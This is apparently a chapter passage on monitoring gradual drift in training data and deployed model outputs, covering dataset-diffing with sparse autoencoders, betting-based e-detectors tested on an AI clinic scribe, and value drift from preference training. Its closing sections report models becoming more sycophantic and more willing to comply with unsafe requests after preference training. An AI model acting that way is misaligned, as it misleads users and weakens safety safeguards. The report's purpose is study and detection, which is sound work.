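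An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two datasets is small enough to ignore. The starting assumption is that they differ by more than a chosen margin, and the test rejects this only if the data provide enough evidence against it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests of this kind using MMD and a related measure. An equivalence test is safer than an ordinary test for approving a new batch because, with too little data, it tends not to find the datasets equivalent, whereas an ordinary test tends to find no difference.

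As with recall and entropy, a small overall change can hide an important loss. If a disease found in 0.1% of reports disappears, the best classifier for telling the two datasets apart will be right only 50.05% of the time. The developer should therefore also report effect sizes for individual categories.

### Finding out what changed

The simplest way to investigate an alarm is to read the documents that the classifier most confidently assigns to each dataset. In the MNIST case, Rabanser and colleagues found that many of the images selected this way were sixes, which led them to the difference in slant.

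Jiang and colleagues developed a way to name the differences automatically. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a tool that researchers had originally developed to study the inner workings of language models. As a language model reads, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, $x$. A sparse autoencoder converts this into an even longer list, $a$, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

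$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes using many entries of $a$ at once. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model names each feature from ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

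Jiang and colleagues compared datasets by running every document through the same model and recording which of 65,536 features were active. They then calculated the share of documents in each dataset that activated each feature and looked for the largest differences. Because this method counts thousands of concepts directly, a rare kind of document is much easier to detect if it has its own feature.

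Tests of the method used film descriptions from different genres and answers written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the known differences, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for neither. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Using a language model to compare the texts instead cost two to eight times as much.

The same features can reveal unexpected combinations within a dataset. In 10,000 examples used to train a model called Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that responses to mathematical prompts often expressed hope, many with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model learned to use the phrase, including in answers to some programming questions. As with OpenAI's goblins, a reviewer would have had little reason to reject any one of these responses.

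### A simpler alternative

A language model can also find differences by reading the texts. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with sparse autoencoders. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model described how two models' responses differed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model uses more tables". An AI judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

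The two methods performed about equally well overall, but their descriptions differed. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form tables. Kempf and colleagues confirmed with a simple count that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

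In another comparison, only the language model detected that one model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A program that measured length would have found this immediately, so simple counts are worth running before either method.

These results may not apply directly to training corpora. Kempf and colleagues compared two responses to the same prompt, whereas two collections of web pages have no such pairs. A language model would have to compare groups of unrelated pages, and might miss rare kinds of page if it read only a sample. The autoencoder method doesn't need pairs and can process every document.

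Experiments with images show the advantage of checking every example. In *LatentDiff* (2026), Flora, Thopalli and colleagues compared pairs of photo collections, each missing one kind of scene, such as dogs with surfboards. The missing scenes made up between about 5% and 50% of the pictures. A method that applied a sparse autoencoder to all the pictures described the missing scenes more accurately than an earlier method that captioned random samples. The earlier method tended to do worse as the missing scenes became rarer.

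The autoencoder had no suitable feature for some scenes, so Flora and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the collections apart. They picked the ten most distinctive pictures from each collection and had AI models caption and compare them. Combining the two methods gave better descriptions than either alone.

### What these comparisons assume

Like control charts, all of these methods need a reference set that doesn't already contain the drift. A two-sample test also doesn't show which dataset is better, so an alarm may mean that the new data lack a fault that the old data had.

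The numbers that represent each document must also preserve the property that changed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a dataset can change while this reduced representation stays the same, although they expect this to be rare unless someone causes it deliberately. For example, an embedding that captures the topic of an X-ray report may barely change when the report leaves out a fracture.

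Sparse autoencoders have gaps as well. The one Jiang and colleagues used had labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, possibly because its maker, Goodfire, had removed many features related to harmful content. That would make it a poor choice for detecting an increase in such content.

Sometimes the texts contain too little evidence. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that had learned in training to assume its user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption, because few of the prompts gave the model a reason to reveal it, and even then it rarely did.

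A developer can check a method by making a known change to a copy of the reference set, much as Rabanser and colleagues altered their pictures. For example, the developer could remove half the fracture reports and see whether the test detects the change. If it doesn't, the developer needs a larger sample, a different representation or a separate count of fractures.

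## AI-written clinic notes: watching for a change nobody specified

An AI scribe drafts a clinic note from a patient's visit, and the doctor edits the draft before signing it. On February 25, 2026, the vendor of a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) updated the model that wrote drafts for the rheumatology department. The vendor gave the date but no details of what had changed. A change in the drafts can carry over into later models' training data, as with the AI-drafted reports described earlier.

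Deciding what to monitor is hard when nobody knows what will change. A narrow monitor, such as a count of wrong drug names, can detect one change quickly but misses all the others. A broad monitor, such as the distance between new and old notes in an embedding, can detect many kinds of change, but it detects each more slowly. Reading the new notes first and then testing whatever looks different invalidates the false-alarm guarantee, because the reader has in effect tested every trait that could have looked different.

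*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose what to watch as the data arrive. A program uses past notes to form a hypothesis about what has changed, and only later notes count as evidence for it. The program can revise the hypothesis after every note.

### Betting on the next note

The method treats monitoring as a betting game. Before each note arrives, the program turns its guess into a scoring rule $f_t$, which gives high scores to notes that fit the suspected change. It then compares the new note's score with the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of $m$ notes from before any change. The difference is the return on the bet:

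$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)$$

Here $X_t$ is the new note and $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ are the calibration notes. If nothing has changed, new notes score about the same as calibration notes on average, so betting on a guess makes no money in the long run. If the guess is right, the returns are positive on average and the winnings compound.

Because nobody knows when a change will begin, the program stakes a new dollar on every note and also keeps betting with its earlier winnings. Its total wealth starts at $M_0 = 0$ and follows

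$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. Zhou and colleagues used 0.5. This formula comes from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of the CUSUM that dates from the 1960s.

Suppose the program guesses that doctors have stopped deleting the draft's opening sentence. A note scores 1 if the doctor kept the sentence and 0 if they deleted it. Doctors kept it in 6 of 30 calibration notes, so the average score is 0.2. A note with the sentence gives a return of 0.8 and multiplies the wealth by 1.4, while a note without it gives a return of −0.2 and multiplies the wealth by 0.9.

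| Note | Opening sentence | Old wealth plus a new dollar | Multiplied by | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Kept | 1.90 | 1.4 | 2.66 |
| 3 | Kept | 3.66 | 1.4 | 5.12 |
| 4 | Deleted | 6.12 | 0.9 | 5.51 |
| 5 | Kept | 6.51 | 1.4 | 9.12 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold, such as $300. If doctors now keep the sentence in 60% of notes, each dollar typically grows by about 17% per note. A dollar staked just after the change would reach $300 after about 36 notes, and the total would get there sooner because it includes all the other stakes.

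### Why the threshold limits false alarms

When nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so the expected wealth equals the number of dollars staked so far. The alarm goes off only when the wealth reaches the threshold of 300 dollars, which statisticians write as $1/\alpha$. By then the program must have staked at least 300 dollars on average, and it stakes one dollar per note, so the average run length is at least 300 notes. This holds however the program guesses, as long as it fixes each guess before the next note arrives.

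Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced the general theory in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, whenever someone stops watching, is at most the expected number of observations so far. Their example used the points margin in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They defined poor play as an average margin of −1 or worse and set the threshold at 1,000. The monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, which limits how much one game can add to the wealth. They didn't need to assume that the margins were normally distributed or that games were independent.

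A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises a false alarm at the first note half the time, and at the 599th otherwise, has an average run length of 300. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that an e-detector cannot behave this way, because its chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations is at most $t\alpha$. With a threshold of 300, $\alpha$ is 1/300, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 notes is at most 10%.

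### What a small calibration set costs

These guarantees require fair bets, and setting a fair bet requires knowing the normal average of the score. In the basketball example, the researchers defined what counted as poor play. Nobody knows exactly how often doctors normally delete an opening sentence, so Zhou and colleagues estimate it from the calibration set.

They call the result an asymptotic e-detector. They prove that the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, but the proof doesn't establish how large a finite set needs to be. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration examples, the average run length met its target in every case except a set of 10 examples with a target of 10,000. They chose 30 examples for their experiments.

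Those averages cover 2,000 simulated streams, each with its own calibration set, but a hospital would usually have only one such set. If that set happens to overstate the normal score, the bets tend to lose and the monitor may hardly ever raise an alarm. A few sets like this can raise the average run length enough to hide others that cause frequent false alarms.

The simulated scores also didn't represent rare traits, for which 30 examples are far too few. In the earlier example, jokes rose from 2% of answers to 3%. With the correct normal rate and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, each joke multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and each other answer multiplies it by 0.99. These are almost the same as the likelihood ratios from that example, so the bet wastes very little evidence. With a threshold of 10,000, a dollar staked when the change happens would need about 4,200 answers to set off the alarm.

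But a calibration set of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing no jokes. The program would then take the normal rate to be zero, so each joke would multiply the wealth by 1.5 and the other answers would leave it unchanged. Because the wealth could never fall, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every 550 answers, instead of averaging at least 10,000 answers between false alarms. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 calibration answers.

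### Letting a language model propose the question

The program estimates when a change happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the examples before that point from those after it, as in the classifier two-sample test. It then uses the classifier's output as the score.

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of representing the examples. One monitor used embeddings, another used sparse autoencoder features, and the third used answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed. The question monitor worked in four steps:

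1. The language model listed key phrases for each past example.
2. A clustering program grouped the phrases into 25 topics and looked for the topics whose frequency had changed most.
3. The language model read those topics and proposed questions, such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?"
4. It answered each question for every past example, and a statistical procedure kept up to four questions whose answers best revealed a change.

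A combined monitor averaged the wealth of the embedding monitor and the question monitor. The average of two e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. If only one monitor's wealth grows, it has to reach twice the threshold, which takes only four or five more notes at the growth rate above.

The researchers compared these adaptive monitors with fixed ones based on embeddings. One fixed monitor measured each example's distance from the center of the calibration data. Others measured the example's similarity to a written description of either the real change or an unrelated one.

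### Restaurants, birds and clinic notes

In the first two experiments, Zhou and colleagues created the changes themselves by choosing more examples with a particular trait. The third used the real scribe update.

| Data | Trait that became more common | Before | After | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance | 52% | 88% | Questions, then combined |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bill | 17% | 64% | Combined, then questions |
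| Bird photographs | White crown | 30% | 95% | Combined, then questions |
| Edits to scribe notes | Unknown | – | – | Combined and embeddings |

For white crowns, all the adaptive monitors took about the same time to detect the change and were much faster than the fixed ones. In most of the streams, the language model found the right question or its opposite, such as whether the bird had a dark crown.

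In the restaurant experiment, even the fixed monitor with a description of ambiance was slow to detect the change. Its designers knew what to watch for, but they measured it poorly, by similarity to a written description. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a fixed monitor that checked whether each review mentioned ambiance, which would probably have been at least as fast as one that had to discover what to check. The results therefore show an advantage over fixed monitors based on embeddings, but not over a well-chosen count.

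They also checked for false alarms only in the monitors that didn't use a language model. The question monitor used the same betting rules and calibration method, so they argue that the result applies to it too. That argument is reasonable, but the question monitor still needs a trial on stable data, as control charts do.

### What had changed in the notes

For the scribe, each example was a list of the doctor's edits to the part of the draft that describes the patient's current illness. The researchers had 300 examples from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The embedding monitor did better than the question monitor, probably because the update altered the structure of the whole draft and not just one or two traits.

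The questions were more useful for finding out what had happened. Across 18 streams, the language model's final choices included 72 questions, and 46 of them were about unneeded content, such as introductory sentences and personal details. On average, the answer to these was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. The department's doctors also reported that the new drafts were better organized and had less unnecessary information.

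The evidence about medical accuracy was mixed. Doctors reported more precise information about medication, and on one question, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect treatment details fell from 59% to 43%. But on another, edits correcting inaccurate information, such as medication orders, rose from 54% to 74%. The new drafts may have contained more errors, or doctors may have had more time to correct them because they had less to delete. It's impossible to tell which from the edits alone. A fall in editing can also mean that doctors have started to trust the drafts too much.

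The percentages probably exaggerate the changes, because the program chose questions whose answers seemed to change. The 18 streams also reused the same 490 notes, so finding a similar question in several streams is not independent confirmation. Even so, the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful than an unexplained alarm, because the questions suggested what to check next.

The question monitor typically cost about $14 to run on a stream of 250 scribe notes, using a small OpenAI model. That was cheap for a hospital, but checking a large corpus this way would be expensive, so a developer could instead run the monitor on a random sample from each batch.

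### How well the method suits slow drift

All the changes in these experiments were sudden, because the streams switched from one pool of examples to another. They were also so large that, by the sample-size formula used earlier, someone who knew what to count would need only about 10 reviews to detect the change in ambiance and 5 photographs to detect the change in yellow bills.

For an example of a slower change, suppose the share of notes that keep the opening sentence rises from 20% by one percentage point every ten notes. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, a dollar tends to shrink until the share passes 24%, after about 38 notes, because losses outweigh gains when they compound. A dollar staked at that point takes about 160 more notes to grow to 300 dollars, and by then the share is 40%.

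A smaller bet responds to smaller changes. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the dollar starts to grow once the share passes 21%. But after a sudden jump to 60%, it grows only about a quarter as fast as with the larger bet. A developer can average the wealth of several programs that use different bet sizes, as Zhou and colleagues did with two monitors.

This calculation assumes that the program already has the right question, which is also harder to find when the change is slow. If a trait rises steadily throughout a stream, the average difference between the first and second halves is only half the total rise. The classifier therefore needs about four times as many examples as it would if the whole rise came at the midpoint. The fixed calibration set helps here, as a fixed reference does on a control chart.

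### Notes that resemble their neighbors

The proof by Zhou and colleagues also assumes that observations are independent. They largely met this condition in their experiments by drawing notes at random from each pool, but real notes arrive in groups from the same doctor or clinic. Xie points out that users also adapt to a model's earlier responses, so successive interactions depend on one another.

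Suppose doctors keep the opening sentence in 20% of notes overall, but one doctor keeps it in 50%. If 50 of that doctor's notes arrive in a row, a dollar bet on the first note will typically grow to about $320 by the last. The monitor would raise an alarm even though no doctor or model had changed.

Shin and colleagues' e-detectors can handle dependent data, but only if each bet is fair given everything that came before. A fixed calibration set can't ensure this, because it averages over all doctors. The hospital could instead give each doctor a separate monitor and calibration set. A developer checking a batch of training data can shuffle the examples first, which breaks up runs of similar examples. Shuffling won't remove ordinary differences between batches, so the calibration set should include examples from many stable batches.

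Like the judges discussed earlier, the language model that answers the questions must stay the same. This is hard to ensure with a commercial model, because deployed models often change without explicit notice to users (*Silent Updates*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues had the model label each note separately and retried failed requests, but these precautions don't protect against an update. If the model changes, the developer can use the new version to answer the questions again for the calibration set.

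Re-scoring old examples can reveal such a change, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that re-scoring can't show whether a judge is still reliable on today's patients. The paper recommends that clinicians also review new cases.

### When the reference period already contains the decline

A monitor can't detect a change that finished before its data began. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a calibration set nor a known starting distribution, because it looks for any point where the data before and after differ. But Saha and Ramdas note that a change at the very start can't be distinguished from no change.

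*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a decline that started too early. Three language models answered questions in 100-turn conversations that required tracking things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. With the full conversation as context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder.

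Şenol meant to use the conversations with constant difficulty as a baseline for setting alarm thresholds in the others. But accuracy collapsed in the constant-difficulty conversations too, so most accuracy monitors had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

Measures that didn't need the correct answers gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity of repeated responses to the same prompt rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Repeated responses can all give the same wrong answer when a model no longer tracks the budget.

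In another version of the experiment, Şenol replaced the earlier conversation with a correct summary, which prevented the early collapse. The remaining changes came from making the questions harder at set times. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini still worked poorly on the other two models, detecting 6 of 18 changes on one and 1 of 18 on the other. The early collapse can't explain this failure, because it didn't occur in these conversations. The rules failed partly because the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34.

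A later version without this delay detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes. But on one of the models, Llama-3 70B, it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty had stayed the same. The same threshold may not suit every model's normal behavior, so developers should set it separately for each model or data source.

Detection was difficult partly because each conversation was short. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80%, a monitor of one conversation reliably detected only drops of about 50 percentage points. Combining 6 conversations at each turn reduced the smallest drop it could reliably detect to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

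The same two problems can affect training data. If a hospital has used a scribe for a year before it starts monitoring, its calibration notes may already include a year of drift. Notes that doctors wrote before the scribe arrived would be a better reference for detecting that drift. If several departments use the same scribe, combining their notes could reveal a small change that no single department would notice.

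### Raising an alarm only for harm

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organization, detected a real gradual change with a simple monitor. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit monitored the inputs to a model that predicts which patients will need hospital care. One input was each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. After March 2023, laboratories used a new test kit, and the distribution of results gradually shifted. The monitor detected the shift in mid-2023.

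Someone had chosen that input in advance, so no program had to discover what to watch. But the alarm didn't show whether the shift mattered. Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit, and the account implies that the predictions changed little because the model gave this input little weight.

A monitor can instead measure the model's errors and ignore changes that do no harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, average the model's loss, such as its error rate, over all the data since monitoring began. Their alarm goes off when

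$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is a cautious low estimate of this average, $U_0$ is a cautious high estimate of the normal loss, and $\epsilon$ is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In most of the experiments, this limit was a fairly generous 25%.

Measuring errors requires correct answers, which are expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a few correct answers with many from another model. Suppose that model grades 1,500 responses and marks 12% as wrong. On another 100 responses, it marks 10% as wrong, while people find errors in 16%. The model's error rate was six percentage points too low on those 100, so adding six points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18% for all the responses. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model grades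 poorly, but a better grader makes it more precise.

They tested the method with one correct answer and 15 ungraded examples at each step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to the pictures that an image classifier had to label. In another, they began giving a language model harder questions at step 200.

| Experiment | Average loss passes the limit | Alarm, combined method | Alarm, correct answers only |
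|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier pictures | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

For the pictures, a method without correct answers never raised an alarm during the experiment. The combined method did modestly better than correct answers alone. With the harder questions, both alarms came more than 200 steps after the average loss passed the limit.

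Averaging over the whole history also makes recent harm harder to detect. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the developer tolerates an increase of five points. The average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 15%. If the error rate instead rises steadily from the start, the current increase is twice the tolerated amount by the time the average reaches the limit. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting harm, but a developer worried about slow drift could also monitor the average over a recent period.

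Like recall and entropy, an average error rate can hide a failure on rare cases. A developer worried about missed fractures would need to monitor errors on fractures separately.

This kind of monitoring works best when people can agree on the right answer, as they usually can for a picture label or a drug name. It is harder to apply to a change in how often a model defers to its users, because someone first has to decide how much deference is too much.

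## Preference data: measuring gradual change in values

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to confront a rude colleague. One answer encourages the user to speak up and another suggests waiting, and a reviewer would accept either. The values in a corpus depend on how often its answers give each kind of advice, so if the share that suggests waiting rises from 50% to 60% over a year, those values have drifted.

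A program can count the word "goblin" without interpreting it. To measure how values change, someone has to choose the questions, the categories for sorting the answers, and the judge that does the sorting. Different choices can produce different trends from the same data.

### Measuring stances during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's values change during training. They defined the model's value on a topic as the shares of its answers that support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and adapted them from prompts written by people in 75 countries.

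At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer took each stance, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same stance as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, although the two models could share a bias.

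The experiments used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a model.

Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share got close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised its share of neutral answers by only 1 point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

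The datasets themselves differed in the same direction. GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, without intending to teach any particular opinion.

Charting only these three categories can hide changes within one of them. Bhatia and colleagues looked more closely at 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If refusals gradually replaced balanced discussions, the chart would show no change.

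### Why ordinary preference data changed less

The researchers then trained the models on preference pairs from two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The stances from fine-tuning mostly persisted. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

One of the training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), shows why this matters. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

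$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this stage, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. If both answers support immigration, a model that becomes more supportive in general raises both probabilities by about the same factor. The difference in brackets hardly changes, so training on the pair barely changes the model's stance.

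Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting drift minimal, but some of the changes they report are large enough that a developer monitoring values would want to know about them. On UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 1 point with DPO and by 20 and 27 points with the two other methods they tested.

### Pairs that disagree

To test their explanation, the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers always disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another model write one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answer as better, and the other reversed the labels.

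They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how many percentage points the favored stance gained in the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic | Stance marked as better | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
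|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |

Preference data can therefore change values a great deal when the paired answers disagree. The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans toward and moves it only partway toward others. The abortion results don't fit that pattern well, perhaps because this model started out at least 86% neutral on the topic.

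The table also can't show which method is inherently stronger. The researchers followed common practice for each method and used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two, so each DPO update could be much larger. PPO also moved stances further when the researchers weakened its penalty.

Developers should therefore chart how much more often a trait appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones. If 60% of both the chosen and the rejected answers are supportive, training on the pairs has little average effect on how supportive the model is. If the share among rejected answers falls to 40%, training pushes the model toward support, even though the chosen answers look the same as before.

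### An uneven mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. From these they built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

An agreement score measures each model's leaning. If a model gives the first group's answer to 70 questions and the second group's to 30, its score is 0.7. If only 60% of its training examples came from the first group, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

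All the models amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions they had trained on. The effect also appeared in the models' full probabilities, so it wasn't just a result of counting each model's most likely answer. Mixing in ordinary tasks didn't prevent it. But when the models reasoned before answering, their leanings stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

The models' answers to questions outside the training set also shifted, but less. Most of that change happened as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%. A corpus that starts near an even split may therefore be especially sensitive to drift.

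Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a leaning. They started with 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning with a mix between 40% and 60% restored an even balance in every version. With DPO, a balanced dataset left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, couldn't restore balance with any mix.

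In both studies, supervised fine-tuning strongly affected values, and the result of later training depended on where it started. Their apparent disagreement about how much preference training matters comes mostly from differences in the data. Liu and colleagues used only questions on which the two groups disagreed, so their experiment resembles the one in which Bhatia and colleagues deliberately widened the gap. One study also measured free-form answers, while the other measured multiple-choice answers.

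### Finding a trait in a model's activations

Another approach scores training examples using a model's activations, the internal lists of numbers that sparse autoencoders also use. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

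1. Write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under both prompts.
3. Use a judge model to discard responses that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior.
4. Average the activations at one layer of the model over each remaining response, then average these across each group.
5. Subtract the second group's average from the first's.

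The result is a vector $v$. To score a training example, the developer runs the model over it, averages the activations to get $h$, and calculates the projection

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This score measures how far the example lies along the trait's direction. If there are only two activations and $v = (3, 4)$, an example at $(2, 1)$ scores $(6+4)/5 = 2$, and one at $(2, 2)$ scores $(6+8)/5 = 2.8$. The developer can then compare the average score of a new batch with that of a reference set.

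Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at different points in the training of Olmo 3. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text. Adding one of these early vectors to the finished model's activations still strengthened the corresponding trait in its responses.

The directions did change, though, and the similarity between the earliest and final vectors was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A developer who extracts a new vector from every new model could mistake a change in the vector for a change in the data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) avoids this by extracting the directions once from the original model and using them at every later checkpoint. A developer measuring a training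 corpus should keep both the model and the vector fixed.

Persona vectors also can't always be built with the usual method, which needs examples of the trait that a model may refuse to produce. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits in two models, and the model refused in 6 of the 106 combinations. Some of these were harmful traits, which a developer might especially want to monitor.

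A projection can also rise for reasons unrelated to the trait it is meant to measure. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models, each fine-tuned for a different trait. On average, about half the length of each model's shift in activations lay along one direction that all 24 shared. Even models trained for opposite traits didn't move in opposite directions. If the scores for many unrelated traits rise together, the developer should suspect a general change before concluding that all those values have drifted.

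### A twentieth of a standard deviation

Suppose each example is scored for deference to the user, and every score in a new batch is a twentieth of a standard deviation higher. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random new example outscores a random old one 51.4% of the time, so nobody could notice the change from a single pair.

The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. The table compares this error with the shift, assuming the developer already knows the old average.

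| Examples | Standard error of the average | Shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |

With 10,000 examples, chance alone would produce a rise this large less than once in three million batches. If the old average also comes from 10,000 examples, the shift is about 3.5 standard errors, which is still clear.

Reviewing answers one at a time would hardly reduce the drift. If reviewers rejected every answer more than two standard deviations above the old average for deference, they would reject about 256 of the 10,000 new answers, compared with 228 before the shift. After 20 such batches, each shifted a twentieth of a standard deviation further than the last, the average answer would be as deferential as one at the 84th percentile of the original data.

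The evidence is weaker when examples are related. Suppose the batch contains ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the scores of answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large as it would be if the scores were independent, and the shift is only 2.6 standard errors.

### Whether scores predict what a model learns

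A shift in the data matters only if it changes the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterns in Dolci, an open preference dataset used for Olmo 3, carried over to a model trained on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool described earlier for comparing datasets, to find features that appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained a Llama model on the data with DPO and checked which features became more common in its responses.

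The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, and 58% when they were about particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had less influence on training. The researchers tested the model on prompts from Dolci itself, and the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

The method also revealed changes in values. Some chosen answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard tests of refusing them. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics. These results show that ordinary preference data can weaken a value when the chosen and rejected answers differ on it.

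Preference training can also weaken the effect of trait vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for evil and sycophancy in Olmo 3 lost much of their effect at the DPO stage. They attribute this to preference data that discouraged harmful content.

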